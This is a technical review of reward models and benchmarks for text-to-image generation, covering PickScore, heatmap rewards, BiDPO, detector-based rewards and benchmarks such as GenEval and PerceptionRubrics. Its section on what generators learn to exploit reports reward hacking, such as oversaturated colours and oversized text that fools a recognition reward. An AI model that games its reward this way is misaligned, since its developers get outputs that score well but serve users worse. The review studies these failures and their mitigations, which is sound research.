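PickScore is a widely used reward for image generators. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a website where people typed a prompt, saw two pictures and chose the better one. They then fine-tuned a CLIP model on about 584,000 of these comparisons. The score is CLIP's usual scaled similarity between the prompt and the picture. It predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for people who had not written the prompts and 56.8% for random guesses.

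PickScore inherits CLIP's difficulty in distinguishing a red mug and a blue plate from a blue mug and a red plate. Even if it gave the swapped image a lower score, that score wouldn't show whether the mug, the plate or the lighting was wrong. GRPO would then penalize every part of the image equally, including a correctly drawn tablecloth.

The training labels have the same limitation. *ToPO* (2026) gives the example of two pictures of a robot that should have the number 42 on its chest. One may win because its number is legible, but the pictures also differ in pose, background and lighting, and the label doesn't show which difference mattered. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes scored a more attractive picture above one that followed the prompt more closely.

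### Human marks on pictures and prompts

RichHF-18K, a dataset of about 18,000 generated pictures, was an early attempt to collect more specific feedback. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark points where a picture looked implausible or didn't match the prompt, and to click on the words in the prompt that the picture didn't reflect. Annotators also rated each picture's plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. For the colour-swapped picture, they would mark the mug and the plate and click on "red" and "blue".

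Three people marked points on each picture. A program turned each point into a disk with a radius of one-twentieth of the picture's height, then averaged the three sets of disks into a heatmap. In a picture 448 pixels high, each disk is about 45 pixels across, so the heatmap can locate a mug 100 pixels wide but not an 8-pixel chip.

Liang and colleagues trained a model to predict all of these annotations. Its heatmaps of implausible areas correlated with the human ones at 0.56, but its heatmaps of mismatches with the prompt correlated at only 0.21. It found 34% of the words that people had marked, and 61% of the words it flagged were correct. Mismatches are hard to predict partly because people have no obvious place to mark an object that the generator left out, such as a plate.

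The predictions were still good enough to improve another generator, Muse. The researchers had Muse draw eight pictures for each of 12,564 prompts and fine-tuned it on the ones with the highest predicted plausibility. On 100 new prompts, people found the fine-tuned model's pictures more plausible in 52% of comparisons and less plausible in 17%. This experiment used only one overall score per picture. In a separate demonstration, the researchers used the heatmaps to select areas for Muse to redraw. Liang and colleagues left the use of heatmaps in reinforcement learning to later work.

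### Heatmaps as rewards

*ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter VLM on the same dataset and used the model's heatmaps as rewards. The model outputs boxes around likely flaws, then a discussion of them, and finally four scores and two heatmaps, one for artifacts and one for mismatches with the prompt.

ImageDoctor's scores for how well a picture matches its prompt correlated with people's scores at 0.81, up from 0.47 for Liang and colleagues' model. The correlation for mismatch heatmaps rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. ImageDoctor is therefore much better at recognising that a picture departs from its prompt than at marking the problem where people did.

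To use the heatmaps in training, Guo and colleagues give each pixel its own reward:

pixel reward = R × (1 − H)

R is the score for the whole picture, and H is the strength of the flaw at a given pixel, from 0 to 1. DenseFlow-GRPO, a version of GRPO, then computes an advantage for each pixel by comparing its reward with the rewards at the same position in the group's other pictures.

Suppose four pictures all have an overall score of 0.8, and ImageDoctor marks the mug in the first with H = 0.5. At a pixel on that mug, the rewards for the four pictures are 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.17, so the first picture gets an advantage of −1.7 there and the others get +0.6. Ordinary GRPO would give all four pictures an advantage of zero because their overall scores are equal.

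Pixels at the same position are not always comparable, since one picture may show a mug there and another a tablecloth. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies faint marks. The advantages would be exactly the same if H were 0.01 instead of 0.5, which is a problem when the heatmaps are unreliable.

Guo and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several rewards and evaluated the results with three automatic metrics:

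| Training | ImageReward | CLIPScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.951 | 2.903 |
| Flow-GRPO with PickScore | 1.002 | 0.941 | 2.940 |
| Flow-GRPO with Liang and colleagues' model | 0.879 | 0.944 | 2.921 |
| Flow-GRPO with ImageDoctor's scores | 1.029 | 0.956 | 2.960 |
| DenseFlow-GRPO with scores and heatmaps | 1.100 | 0.969 | 3.000 |

Adding the heatmaps raised ImageReward by more than twice as much as switching from PickScore to ImageDoctor's scores did, UnifiedReward by about twice as much, and CLIPScore by slightly less. However, all three metrics are learned models that give one score per picture, and CLIPScore shares CLIP's weakness at binding attributes to objects. The results support a general improvement in quality, but don't show that the generator became better at putting colours on the right objects.

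### Pairs that differ in one region

*Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization* describes BiDPO, which trains on preference pairs instead of using a reward model. A program builds the pairs from generated images. A detector and a segmentation model find the objects in each image, and a VLM describes each object. The program then changes a detail in the caption, and an image editor makes the same change in the image. A VLM discards pairs in which the image and caption don't match.

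This produced about 57,000 original and 95,000 edited pictures, and nearly half of the edits concern colour. If a picture contains exactly two objects, the program also creates captions that teach binding directly by swapping the objects' colours or giving both the same colour.

A diffusion model doesn't readily give the probability of a picture, so Diffusion-DPO, on which BiDPO builds, uses the error in predicting noise instead. Let d be the squared error of the model in training minus that of its frozen copy. A negative d means that training has improved the prediction. For a picture with a right and a wrong caption, the loss is

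loss = −log σ( −k × [d(picture, right caption) − d(picture, wrong caption)] )

where k is positive and depends on the noise level. The loss falls if the model predicts the noise better with the right caption or worse with the wrong one.

BiDPO applies this loss twice, once to the original picture and once to the edited one. For the original, "a red mug and a blue plate" is the right caption and "a blue mug and a red plate" is the wrong one. For the edited picture, the right and wrong captions are swapped. Each caption is right once and wrong once, so the model can't lower the total loss just by getting worse at one of them.

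A mask then multiplies the loss by 1 inside the boxes of the edited objects and by 0.5 elsewhere. This shifts the emphasis only modestly, since a mug whose box fills 5% of the picture gets 9.5% of the total weight. The researchers don't use the mask for counts and positions, which depend on the whole picture.

The table compares versions of Stable Diffusion XL trained in different ways. The first two columns give results on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of prompts with several objects. The third gives the share of prompts for two differently coloured objects that each version got right on GenEval, another benchmark.

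| Training | Colour | Average | Two coloured objects (GenEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 43.6 | 19% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.7 | 43.3 | 20% |
| DPO comparing pictures only | 67.4 | 45.6 | 23% |
| DPO comparing captions in one direction | 23.3 | 13.5 | 2% |
| BiDPO without the mask | 77.0 | 53.1 | 23% |
| BiDPO with the mask | 79.4 | 54.4 | 23% |

Nearly all the gain came from using the pairs in both directions, and the mask added only 1.3 points to the average. Comparing captions in one direction ruined the model, probably because it could lower the loss by making its predictions for wrong captions worse.

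BiDPO raised the colour-binding score by 20 points on T2I-CompBench but by only 4 on GenEval. The gap may partly reflect the tests' different scales, but BiDPO's training also included pictures made from 5,600 T2I-CompBench prompts. The main text says these prompts came from the benchmark's test set, while the appendix says they came from its training set. Their number matches the size of the training set, so the model probably wasn't trained on the test prompts themselves, but it was trained on prompts of the same style. Scores rose by 14 points for shape and 18 for texture, but by only 2 for spatial relations.

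On GenEval 2, a harder benchmark, the researchers applied BiDPO to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and grouped the results by the number of elements, such as objects and attributes, that a prompt requires:

| Elements in the prompt | Before BiDPO | After BiDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52.0 | 52.2 |
| 4 | 30.0 | 40.8 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 18.3 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 27.6 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 14.2 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 9.3 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
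| 10 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

BiDPO made almost no difference on the simplest prompts and helped most on prompts with six or seven elements. Prompts with ten elements still nearly always failed. The scores before training are all even numbers, which suggests about 50 prompts per level, so the size of each gain is uncertain.

*ToPO* looks for the relevant region without bounding boxes. It adds the same noise to both pictures in a preference pair and compares the frozen model's errors at each location. A large difference in error marks a location where the model responds differently to the two pictures.

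### Rewards from detectors

A program can also check a picture with a detector. *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) used Grounded-SAM, which outlines whatever a phrase names, to compute a reward for attribute binding. For a red mug and a blue plate, it outlines "red" and "mug" separately, then "blue" and "plate". The reward depends on the IoU of the two outlines in each pair and on the model's confidence.

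The table shows the IoU for several pictures made from the mug-and-plate prompt, assuming perfect outlines and a mug and plate of equal area.

| Picture | "Red" and "mug" | "Blue" and "plate" |
|---|---|---|
| A red mug to the left of a blue plate | 1 | 1 |
| A blue mug to the left of a red plate | 0 | 0 |
| A blue mug to the left of a blue plate | 0 | 0.5 |
| A red mug to the right of a blue plate | 1 | 1 |
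| A red mug with two handles, to the left of a blue plate | 1 | 1 |
| The correct picture, on a red tablecloth with nine times the mug's area | 0.1 | 1 |

The check catches the swapped colours, which CLIP-style scores tend to miss. But it accepts a mug on the wrong side or with an extra handle, and it penalises a correct picture because the tablecloth is red. Huang and colleagues check positions with a separate detector-based reward.

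During training, the generator draws several pictures per prompt, a program keeps those whose reward exceeds a threshold, and the generator trains on them, with more weight on higher-scoring pictures. The detector examines regions, but training uses only one reward score per picture.

The benchmark measures attributes with a different model, which answers questions such as "a red mug?". Huang and colleagues also tried using that metric as the reward. The table compares both versions on the metric and on human ratings.

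| Training of Stable Diffusion 2 | Colour, metric | Colour, people | Shape, metric | Shape, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.507 | 0.775 | 0.422 | 0.659 |
| Grounded-SAM as reward | 0.641 | 0.825 | 0.455 | 0.657 |
| The metric itself as reward | 0.660 | 0.832 | 0.479 | 0.704 |

On colour, training with the detector's reward did nearly as well as training on the metric itself, and people also saw an improvement. On shape, the metric rose but the human rating did not, possibly because an outline for "tall" or "oval" is hard to define apart from the object. People rated only about 50 pictures per category for each model, so small differences are uncertain.

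*Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) argues that PickScore and newer VLM-based rewards often can't assess how several objects are arranged, and it presents a reward model trained specifically for spatial relations. *SpatialReward* (2026) also focuses on object positions and reports closer agreement with human judgments than existing reward models achieve.

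### What generators learn to exploit

A generator trained against any of these rewards may learn to produce pictures that score well but look bad. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of the generator Janus-Pro trained with different rewards. The version trained with HPS, a preference score similar to PickScore, produced oversaturated colours and followed prompts less accurately. Those trained with the detector Grounding DINO, or with ORM, a VLM that judges whether a picture matches its prompt, produced simple scenes centred on the named objects. Every version produced distorted and duplicated objects, such as extra limbs.

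One test of reward models used 202 pairs of images to see which image in each pair each reward model preferred. Both images in a pair were generated from the same prompt, but one was clean and the other had visible distortions.

| Reward | Clean picture higher | Tie | Distorted picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
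| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

The detector gave both pictures the same score in 71% of pairs. A deformed tennis racket that it can still recognise gets the same score as a normal one, so this feedback does not train the generator to draw the racket properly. HPS rarely gives tied scores, but its preferences were close to chance.

To reduce artifacts, Hong and colleagues introduce ArtifactReward. They ask a 7-billion-parameter VLM whether a picture contains artifacts, using a prompt refined automatically on about 200 labelled pictures, and take the probability of "no" as the reward. With the larger version of Janus-Pro, training on HPS alone lowered realism, as judged by GPT-4o, from 0.55 to 0.47, while adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.66. With the smaller version, HPS alone improved realism, so the loss of realism depends on the generator as well as the reward.

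People's judgments give a clearer measurement. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the generator FLUX.1 to draw requested text, such as the words on a sign, and rewarded it when a text-recognition program could read the text. People then compared pictures from four models and chose the best on each criterion.

| Model | Recognition score | Text accuracy | Match with prompt | Image quality |
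|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1 | not given | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, trained further | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Tie | | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

Flow-GRPO raised the recognition score to 0.95, but people chose its images for quality only a quarter as often as the original model's. The generator had learned to write very large letters in unnatural scenes, yet people usually judged the two models' text equally accurate. Wang and colleagues' own method, GDRO, reached 0.87 without a loss of quality. It learns from pictures generated in advance and includes a term that keeps the best ones likely, so the training method also affects how much a generator exploits a reward.

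The recognition program also made the opposite mistake, giving only 0.50 to a picture whose text was correct but too slanted for it to read. A generator trained on this reward will avoid slanted writing even when a user would like it.

GRPO can amplify small biases in a reward. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the HPSv2 score kept rising while the pictures became severely oversaturated after about 160 steps. The paper attributes this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With UnifiedReward, the pictures gradually became unnaturally dark.

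Developers of the strongest image generators now add rewards that discourage the generators from exploiting reward models in known ways. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encourage garbled text that nobody requested. A checker can penalise this text from a single image. For gradual changes, such as a drift in style, the checker compares the new image with one that the frozen original model made from the same prompt. Developers can use these checks only for problems they have already noticed.

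*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that localised feedback makes rewards harder to exploit. This is plausible for distortions, since ImageDoctor's artifact heatmaps agree fairly well with people's (correlation 0.57). Its heatmaps of mismatches with the prompt agree much less, so a generator could still give a mug the colour the prompt specified for a plate without the heatmap marking the error.

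## How alignment on visual detail is measured

A benchmark score reflects the scorer's mistakes as well as the tested model's. This is a serious problem for visual detail, because the scorer is usually a CLIP-style encoder, a detector or a VLM with weaknesses much like the model's own.

### Why similarity and averages hide a fatal error

CLIPScore is the similarity between CLIP's vector for an image and its vector for a text. It needs no reference caption, but it has the same trouble with binding as CLIP. CLIP's text encoder also reads at most 77 tokens, so a wrong colour in the fifth sentence of a long caption may not affect the score.

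Claim-based scores such as DCScore cover the whole caption but average over its claims. If one claim in ten is wrong, precision is 90% whether the error concerns the main object or a minor detail. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptionRubrics*, argue that people don't judge errors this way. One wrong digit can make a description of a financial table useless, however good the rest is.

The benchmark has 1,038 detailed images, including street scenes, charts, medical scans and app screens. Three leading VLMs described each image, then ranked and rewrote one another's descriptions for up to two rounds. The benchmark includes an image only if the models agreed on a best caption, which people then checked. This rule may have removed some of the hardest images, since strong models are most likely to disagree on those.

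Gemini 3 Pro then turned the captions, which average 770 words, into 10,718 yes-or-no checks called rubrics, and people refined them. About four per image are must-right rubrics, which cover essential facts. About six are easy-wrong rubrics, which cover details that other models had got wrong. The model under test describes the image, and a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, decides which rubrics the description meets. The score is

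G = 1 if the description meets every must-right rubric, otherwise 0

score = G × (easy-wrong rubrics met) / (all easy-wrong rubrics)

Suppose the mug photograph has four must-right rubrics, including the mug's colour, and six easy-wrong ones, including the chip. Two captions that each meet nine of the ten can then get very different scores:

| Only error in the caption | Rubrics met | Plain average | PerceptionRubrics score |
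|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |
| It leaves out the chip | 9 of 10 | 90% | 5/6 = 83% |
| It calls the red mug blue | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0% |

The table shows results for some of the 25 models that Wei and colleagues tested. They did not include GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Overall | Natural scenes | Screens and interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite (best overall) | 70.07% | 79.20% | 59.07% |
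| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.88% | 78.89% | 54.10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (best open model) | 61.61% | 68.51% | 54.76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.23% | 57.75% | 59.53% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 12.59% | 23.89% | 7.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.37% | 20.70% | 5.13% |

The must-right gate magnifies differences between models, so GPT-4o's score of 12.59% does not mean that it gets seven-eighths of the details wrong. If a model had the same chance p of meeting each rubric, independently of the others, an image with four must-right rubrics would score p⁴ × p = p⁵ on average. A score of 12.59% would then correspond to a p of about 0.66, while 61.61% and 70.07% would correspond to about 0.91 and 0.93. Real rubrics differ in difficulty, so these values are approximate, but they suggest that the best open model, which trails by 8 points overall, trails by perhaps 2 points on a typical rubric.

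The same arithmetic bears on what Wei and colleagues call the reliability gap. Models meet most single rubrics but often fail to meet all the must-right ones for an image, and the gap narrows as models improve. They attribute this to inconsistent perception in weaker models. But p and p⁴ also move closer together as p approaches 1, so the pattern could arise even if a model's errors were independent.

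### Is the gate arbitrary?

Someone has to decide which facts are essential, and that decision determines whether an error removes a sixth of the score or all of it. A buyer checking the mug for damage would count the chip as essential.

Scoring without the gate would probably rank models in much the same order, since across six models the share of images that passed the gate rose almost linearly with accuracy on the easy-wrong rubrics (R² of about 0.98). The gate matters far more when scoring a single caption, and it would also matter in training, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of captions that all score 0. The gate does not penalize a false statement that no rubric covers.

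Evidence that the benchmark agrees with people is encouraging but limited. Wei and colleagues compared it with people's votes on the site Vision Arena. Both ranked five models in the same order, with a correlation of 0.92 between their scores. Two older captioning benchmarks, DOCCI and DetailCaps, agreed with the votes less well. A random ordering would have only a 1 in 120 chance of matching, but the five models range from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, so they are fairly easy to tell apart. Votes on models also can't show whether people would give a particular caption zero.

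GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, used as judges, ranked three test models in the same order, though GPT-5.5 gave scores about 6 points higher. The choice of caption writers may matter more. Seed and Gemini models took the top four places, and models from both families helped write the reference captions. GPT models also helped write them but ranked lower.

### Questions and detectors for generated pictures

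TIFA and VQAScore both use a vision-language model (VLM) to check a generated picture against its prompt. In TIFA, a language model turns the prompt into questions with known answers, the VLM answers them from the picture, and the score is the share it gets right. For "a red mug to the left of a blue plate", five questions might cover the two objects, their two colours and their relative position. A picture with the colours swapped would fail both colour questions and score 3/5. VQAScore asks the VLM only whether the picture shows the whole prompt, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score.

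GenEval has 553 prompts covering single objects, pairs of objects, colours, counts, positions, and colours assigned to two objects. A detector trained on COCO photographs finds the objects in each generated picture. GenEval then masks the background so that CLIP can identify each object's colour, and compares box coordinates to check positions. It marks each picture as right or wrong.

When GenEval appeared in 2023, its verdicts matched people's on 83% of pictures. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected 23,226 human judgments on pictures from eight generators to test whether this still held. The second column shows the share of pictures that people accepted, and the third shows the share that GenEval accepted. The last column is a calculation explained below.

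| Generator | People | GenEval | Judge with a constant 15% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6% | 53.5% | 54.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.2% | 69.8% | 67.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0% | 69.6% | 68.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 73.1% | 62.9% | 66.2% |
| Bagel | 87.7% | 78.8% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4% | 81.4% | 79.7% |
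| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1% | 75.4% | 80.2% |

GenEval's scores were close to human judgment for the oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for the newest. It also scored Bagel 3.4 points above Gemini, although people rated Bagel 5.4 points lower. These discrepancies are larger than the 2 to 3 point improvements that papers often report on this benchmark.

Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to changes in the pictures, which the detector and CLIP can no longer judge reliably. GenEval's rules also reject some correct pictures. Masking works badly on objects with holes, which distorts their colours, and a suitcase under a table can fail the position test because their bounding boxes overlap too much.

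A simpler effect could explain much of the gap. Suppose GenEval had always misjudged 15% of correct pictures and 15% of wrong ones. These mistakes would nearly cancel out for a generator that is right about half the time, but almost all of them would lower the score of one that is right 93% of the time. The last column shows the scores such a judge would give, which are within 5 points of GenEval's actual scores for every generator. GenEval may therefore be almost as accurate on single pictures as it was in 2023, but much less useful because the generators have improved.

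A GenEval rejection is now weak evidence that a strong generator's picture is wrong. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 pictures that GenEval had rejected and accepted 190 of them. Researchers still use GenEval's original detector, as *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) does. That paper also estimates how much scores vary by chance. With one picture per prompt, the standard deviation was about 1.3 points for one generator and 2.4 for another, and averaging four pictures per prompt halved it.

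### What GenEval 2 changed

GenEval 2 has 800 harder prompts and replaces the detector with a VLM. Each prompt contains three to ten "atoms", meaning objects, attributes, relations or counts. The mug-and-plate prompt has five atoms. Half of the 40 kinds of object are not in COCO, and the relations include "behind" and verbs such as "chasing".

Qwen-Image, the best generator in a human evaluation, got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. One wrong atom fails the whole prompt, so even if errors were independent, 85.3% accuracy on atoms would give only about 38% on prompts. Counting, positions and verbs were the hardest. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but placed them correctly only 60% of the time.

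The new score, Soft-TIFA, is computed by asking the VLM one question per atom and recording the probability it assigns to the right answer. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities measures what share of the atoms are right. The geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n probabilities, measures whether the whole picture is right. For the colour-swapped picture, suppose the probabilities are 0.99 for each object, 0.95 for the position and 0.10 for each colour. The arithmetic mean is 0.63 and the geometric mean is 0.39. A single value near zero pulls the geometric mean down, so it acts as a softer gate.

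Kamath and colleagues used AUROC to measure agreement with people. AUROC is the probability that a picture people accepted scores higher than one they rejected, so guessing would give 50%.

| Score | AUROC on GenEval 2 |
|---|---|
| TIFA | 91.6% |
| VQAScore | 92.4% |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | 93.0% |
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | 94.5% |

The differences are modest, and the test mixes pictures from weak and strong generators and prompts of very different lengths. A metric can therefore do well partly by separating pictures made from easy prompts from the rest. Soft-TIFA also overstates absolute performance. Without rewritten prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image averaged 44.6% on the geometric mean, while people accepted 31.0% of its pictures, a gap of 13.6 points that is nearly as large as the one that discredited GenEval.

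There is better evidence that Soft-TIFA will become outdated more slowly than VQAScore. Kamath and colleagues ran both metrics with three VLMs released at different times. VQAScore agreed less with people on pictures from generators newer than the VLM. Soft-TIFA's agreement also fell, but by less. They measured agreement with AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of correct pictures, so the constant-error explanation doesn't apply, and the pictures seem to have become harder to judge.

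### Agreement with people by kind of error

T2I-CompBench++ uses different tools to score eight skills: colour, shape, texture, two-dimensional position, three-dimensional position, other relations such as "holding", counting, and complex prompts. *T2I-FineEval* (Hosseini, Izadi and colleagues, 2025) tested the tools from the original T2I-CompBench against human ratings. The table gives average rank correlations over pictures from six older image-generation methods.

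| Kind of detail | T2I-CompBench's own score | TIFA | T2I-FineEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.77 (questions) | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Shape | 0.37 (questions) | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Texture | 0.61 (questions) | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Position | 0.50 (detector) | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Other relations | 0.23 (CLIPScore) | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Question-based scoring worked well for colour, and the detector was best for positions. Hosseini and colleagues' own method, T2I-FineEval, uses questions about crops of single objects and pairs of objects as well as the whole picture, which helped most with shape.

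CLIPScore also barely distinguishes between image generators. *Infinity and Beyond* (Shahabadi, Sepasian et al., 2025) tested six generators on T2I-CompBench++. Their CLIPScores for non-spatial relations all lay between 0.308 and 0.316, while their colour scores ranged from 0.407 to 0.827.

A detector trained on a fixed set of objects can't check for others, such as an albatross. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a detector that accepts any object name, and a language model supplies synonyms and broader terms such as "seabird". The program crops each object it finds, and a VLM answers a question such as "What color is the mug?" without being told the expected colour. A language model then compares the answer with the prompt and gives partial credit for near matches, such as turquoise for blue. SANEval also describes the errors it finds. For the colour-swapped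 picture, it would report that the prompt called for a red mug but the picture shows a blue one.

Four people rated 500 pictures from 1 to 5, and Pramanik and colleagues calculated how well each benchmark's scores correlated with the ratings. The researchers used only objects that all three benchmarks could recognise.

| Benchmark | Position | Counting | Colour | Shape | Texture | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
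| SANEval | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| T2I-CompBench++ | 0.03 | −0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| GenEval | 0.05 | −0.22 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.03 |

SANEval did best, but its correlation of 0.22 with the ratings accounts for only about 5% of their variation. The correlation fell to 0.10 when the researchers used the exact average rating instead of rounding it to a whole number. The four raters agreed closely, so noisy ratings don't explain the weak result. In a separate audit, 96.6% of the boxes SANEval returned were correct, but the audit didn't count objects the detector missed, which SANEval treats as absent from the picture.

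This result differs sharply from the 0.77 that Hosseini and colleagues reported for colour. Pramanik and colleagues used newer generators, which may have made fewer obvious errors for a score to detect. The prompts and rating methods also differed. *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that one set of skills or human ratings is not enough to compare such scores reliably. SANEval's diagnoses may still help a developer find errors, but its scores are a poor substitute for human ratings of single pictures.

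### Preference pairs for reward models

Benchmarks for reward models usually measure accuracy on preference pairs, the share of pairs in which the model scores the better response higher. Guessing gives 50%. The table describes three widely used benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Contents | Best score found |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,247 | 181 general, 749 hallucination, 317 reasoning | 73.1% (VL-MDR, 2026) |
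| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 | Correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety, visual questions | 72% (early 2025) |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 4,000 | 1,000 each for image generation, image editing, mixed text and images, visual reasoning | 77.0% (MJ1, 2026) |

None of these benchmarks reports how many of its pairs depend on an attribute, a relation or a small object. In VL-RewardBench, the most relevant pairs are the 749 on hallucination, 60% of the total. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) includes 623 pairs on the correctness of long answers and 1,200 on short visual questions, together 35% of the benchmark, but some of these depend on reasoning or knowledge instead of visual detail. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall accuracy, 72%, but that figure is weak evidence of how well they judge visual detail because much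 of the test covered safety and reasoning.

Overall accuracy can hide such differences even within one benchmark. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents VL-MDR, a reward model that predicts which skills matter for a question, such as counting or locating objects, and then scores the response on those skills. In the paper's comparison, VL-MDR has the best overall score on VL-RewardBench, just ahead of Skywork-VL-Reward, but Skywork-VL-Reward leads by 79.8% to 75.2% on hallucination pairs.

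Some of these models may also score higher because they saw test pairs in training. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues found that 326 of VL-RewardBench's pairs overlap with RLAIF-V, a popular training set. Models trained on RLAIF-V judged 80% of those pairs correctly, compared with 60 to 64% for models that had never seen them. This advantage, which disappeared on the other 921 pairs, added 4 to 5 points to the overall benchmark score, more than the gap between many competing models. VL-MDR's training data include RLAIF-V, so its score may be inflated too.

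*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) uses harder pairs. For the three generation tasks, nine AI judges compared each candidate pair, and the researchers removed pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three people then rated each remaining pair. The researchers kept about half, dropping pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner. This filtering partly explains why people agreed on 95.6% of the final pairs.

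GPT-4o averaged 59.7%, far behind Gemini 3 Pro and Kumar and colleagues' MJ1. Older metrics did badly on the image generation task, with CLIPScore at 51.0%, VQAScore at 58.3% and PickScore at 58.6%.

Judge models were less accurate when comparing two outputs from the same model. On image generation, Gemini 3 Pro matched human preferences on 79.7% of pairs from different generators but 70.4% of pairs from the same one. The lower figure is more relevant to GRPO, which compares outputs of a single model. Judge models also favoured reasoning that included pictures. GPT-5 was right 88% of the time when only the better response contained a picture, but 39% of the time when only the worse one did.

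### Does benchmark accuracy predict better models?

Hu and colleagues had seven judges each pick the best of eight outputs to test whether accuracy on the benchmark predicts better choices. On all four tasks, more accurate judges picked better outputs, with correlations above 0.8. With GPT-5 as the judge, FLUX's score on a separate image benchmark rose from 73% to 79%. Each correlation is based on only seven judges, but the pattern held for both a weaker and a stronger model on every task.

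Choosing among eight outputs puts much less strain on a reward model than training does. The outputs come from a model that hasn't learned to exploit the reward model, whereas PPO and GRPO keep pushing the model they train towards whatever scores highly, such as the oversaturated pictures that HPS rewarded. *RewardBench 2* reports that text-only reward models have improved on benchmarks without a matching improvement in the models trained with those reward models. Benchmark accuracy is therefore reasonable evidence that a reward model can select outputs, but weak evidence that it is safe to train against.

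### Controls for a sound test

- Repeat the test without images, as CompHall does, or use paired images, as Winoground does.
- Show each pair of responses in both orders, and count a verdict only if it is right both times. Multimodal RewardBench 2 counts the orders separately, so a judge that always picks the first response still scores 50%.
- Compare scores with human judgments of single captions or pictures, not just rankings of models, and repeat the comparison with outputs from newer models.
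- Report objects, attributes, relations and counts separately, with the number of items in each. A caption benchmark should also separate omissions from false statements, so that a very short caption can't pass for a good one.
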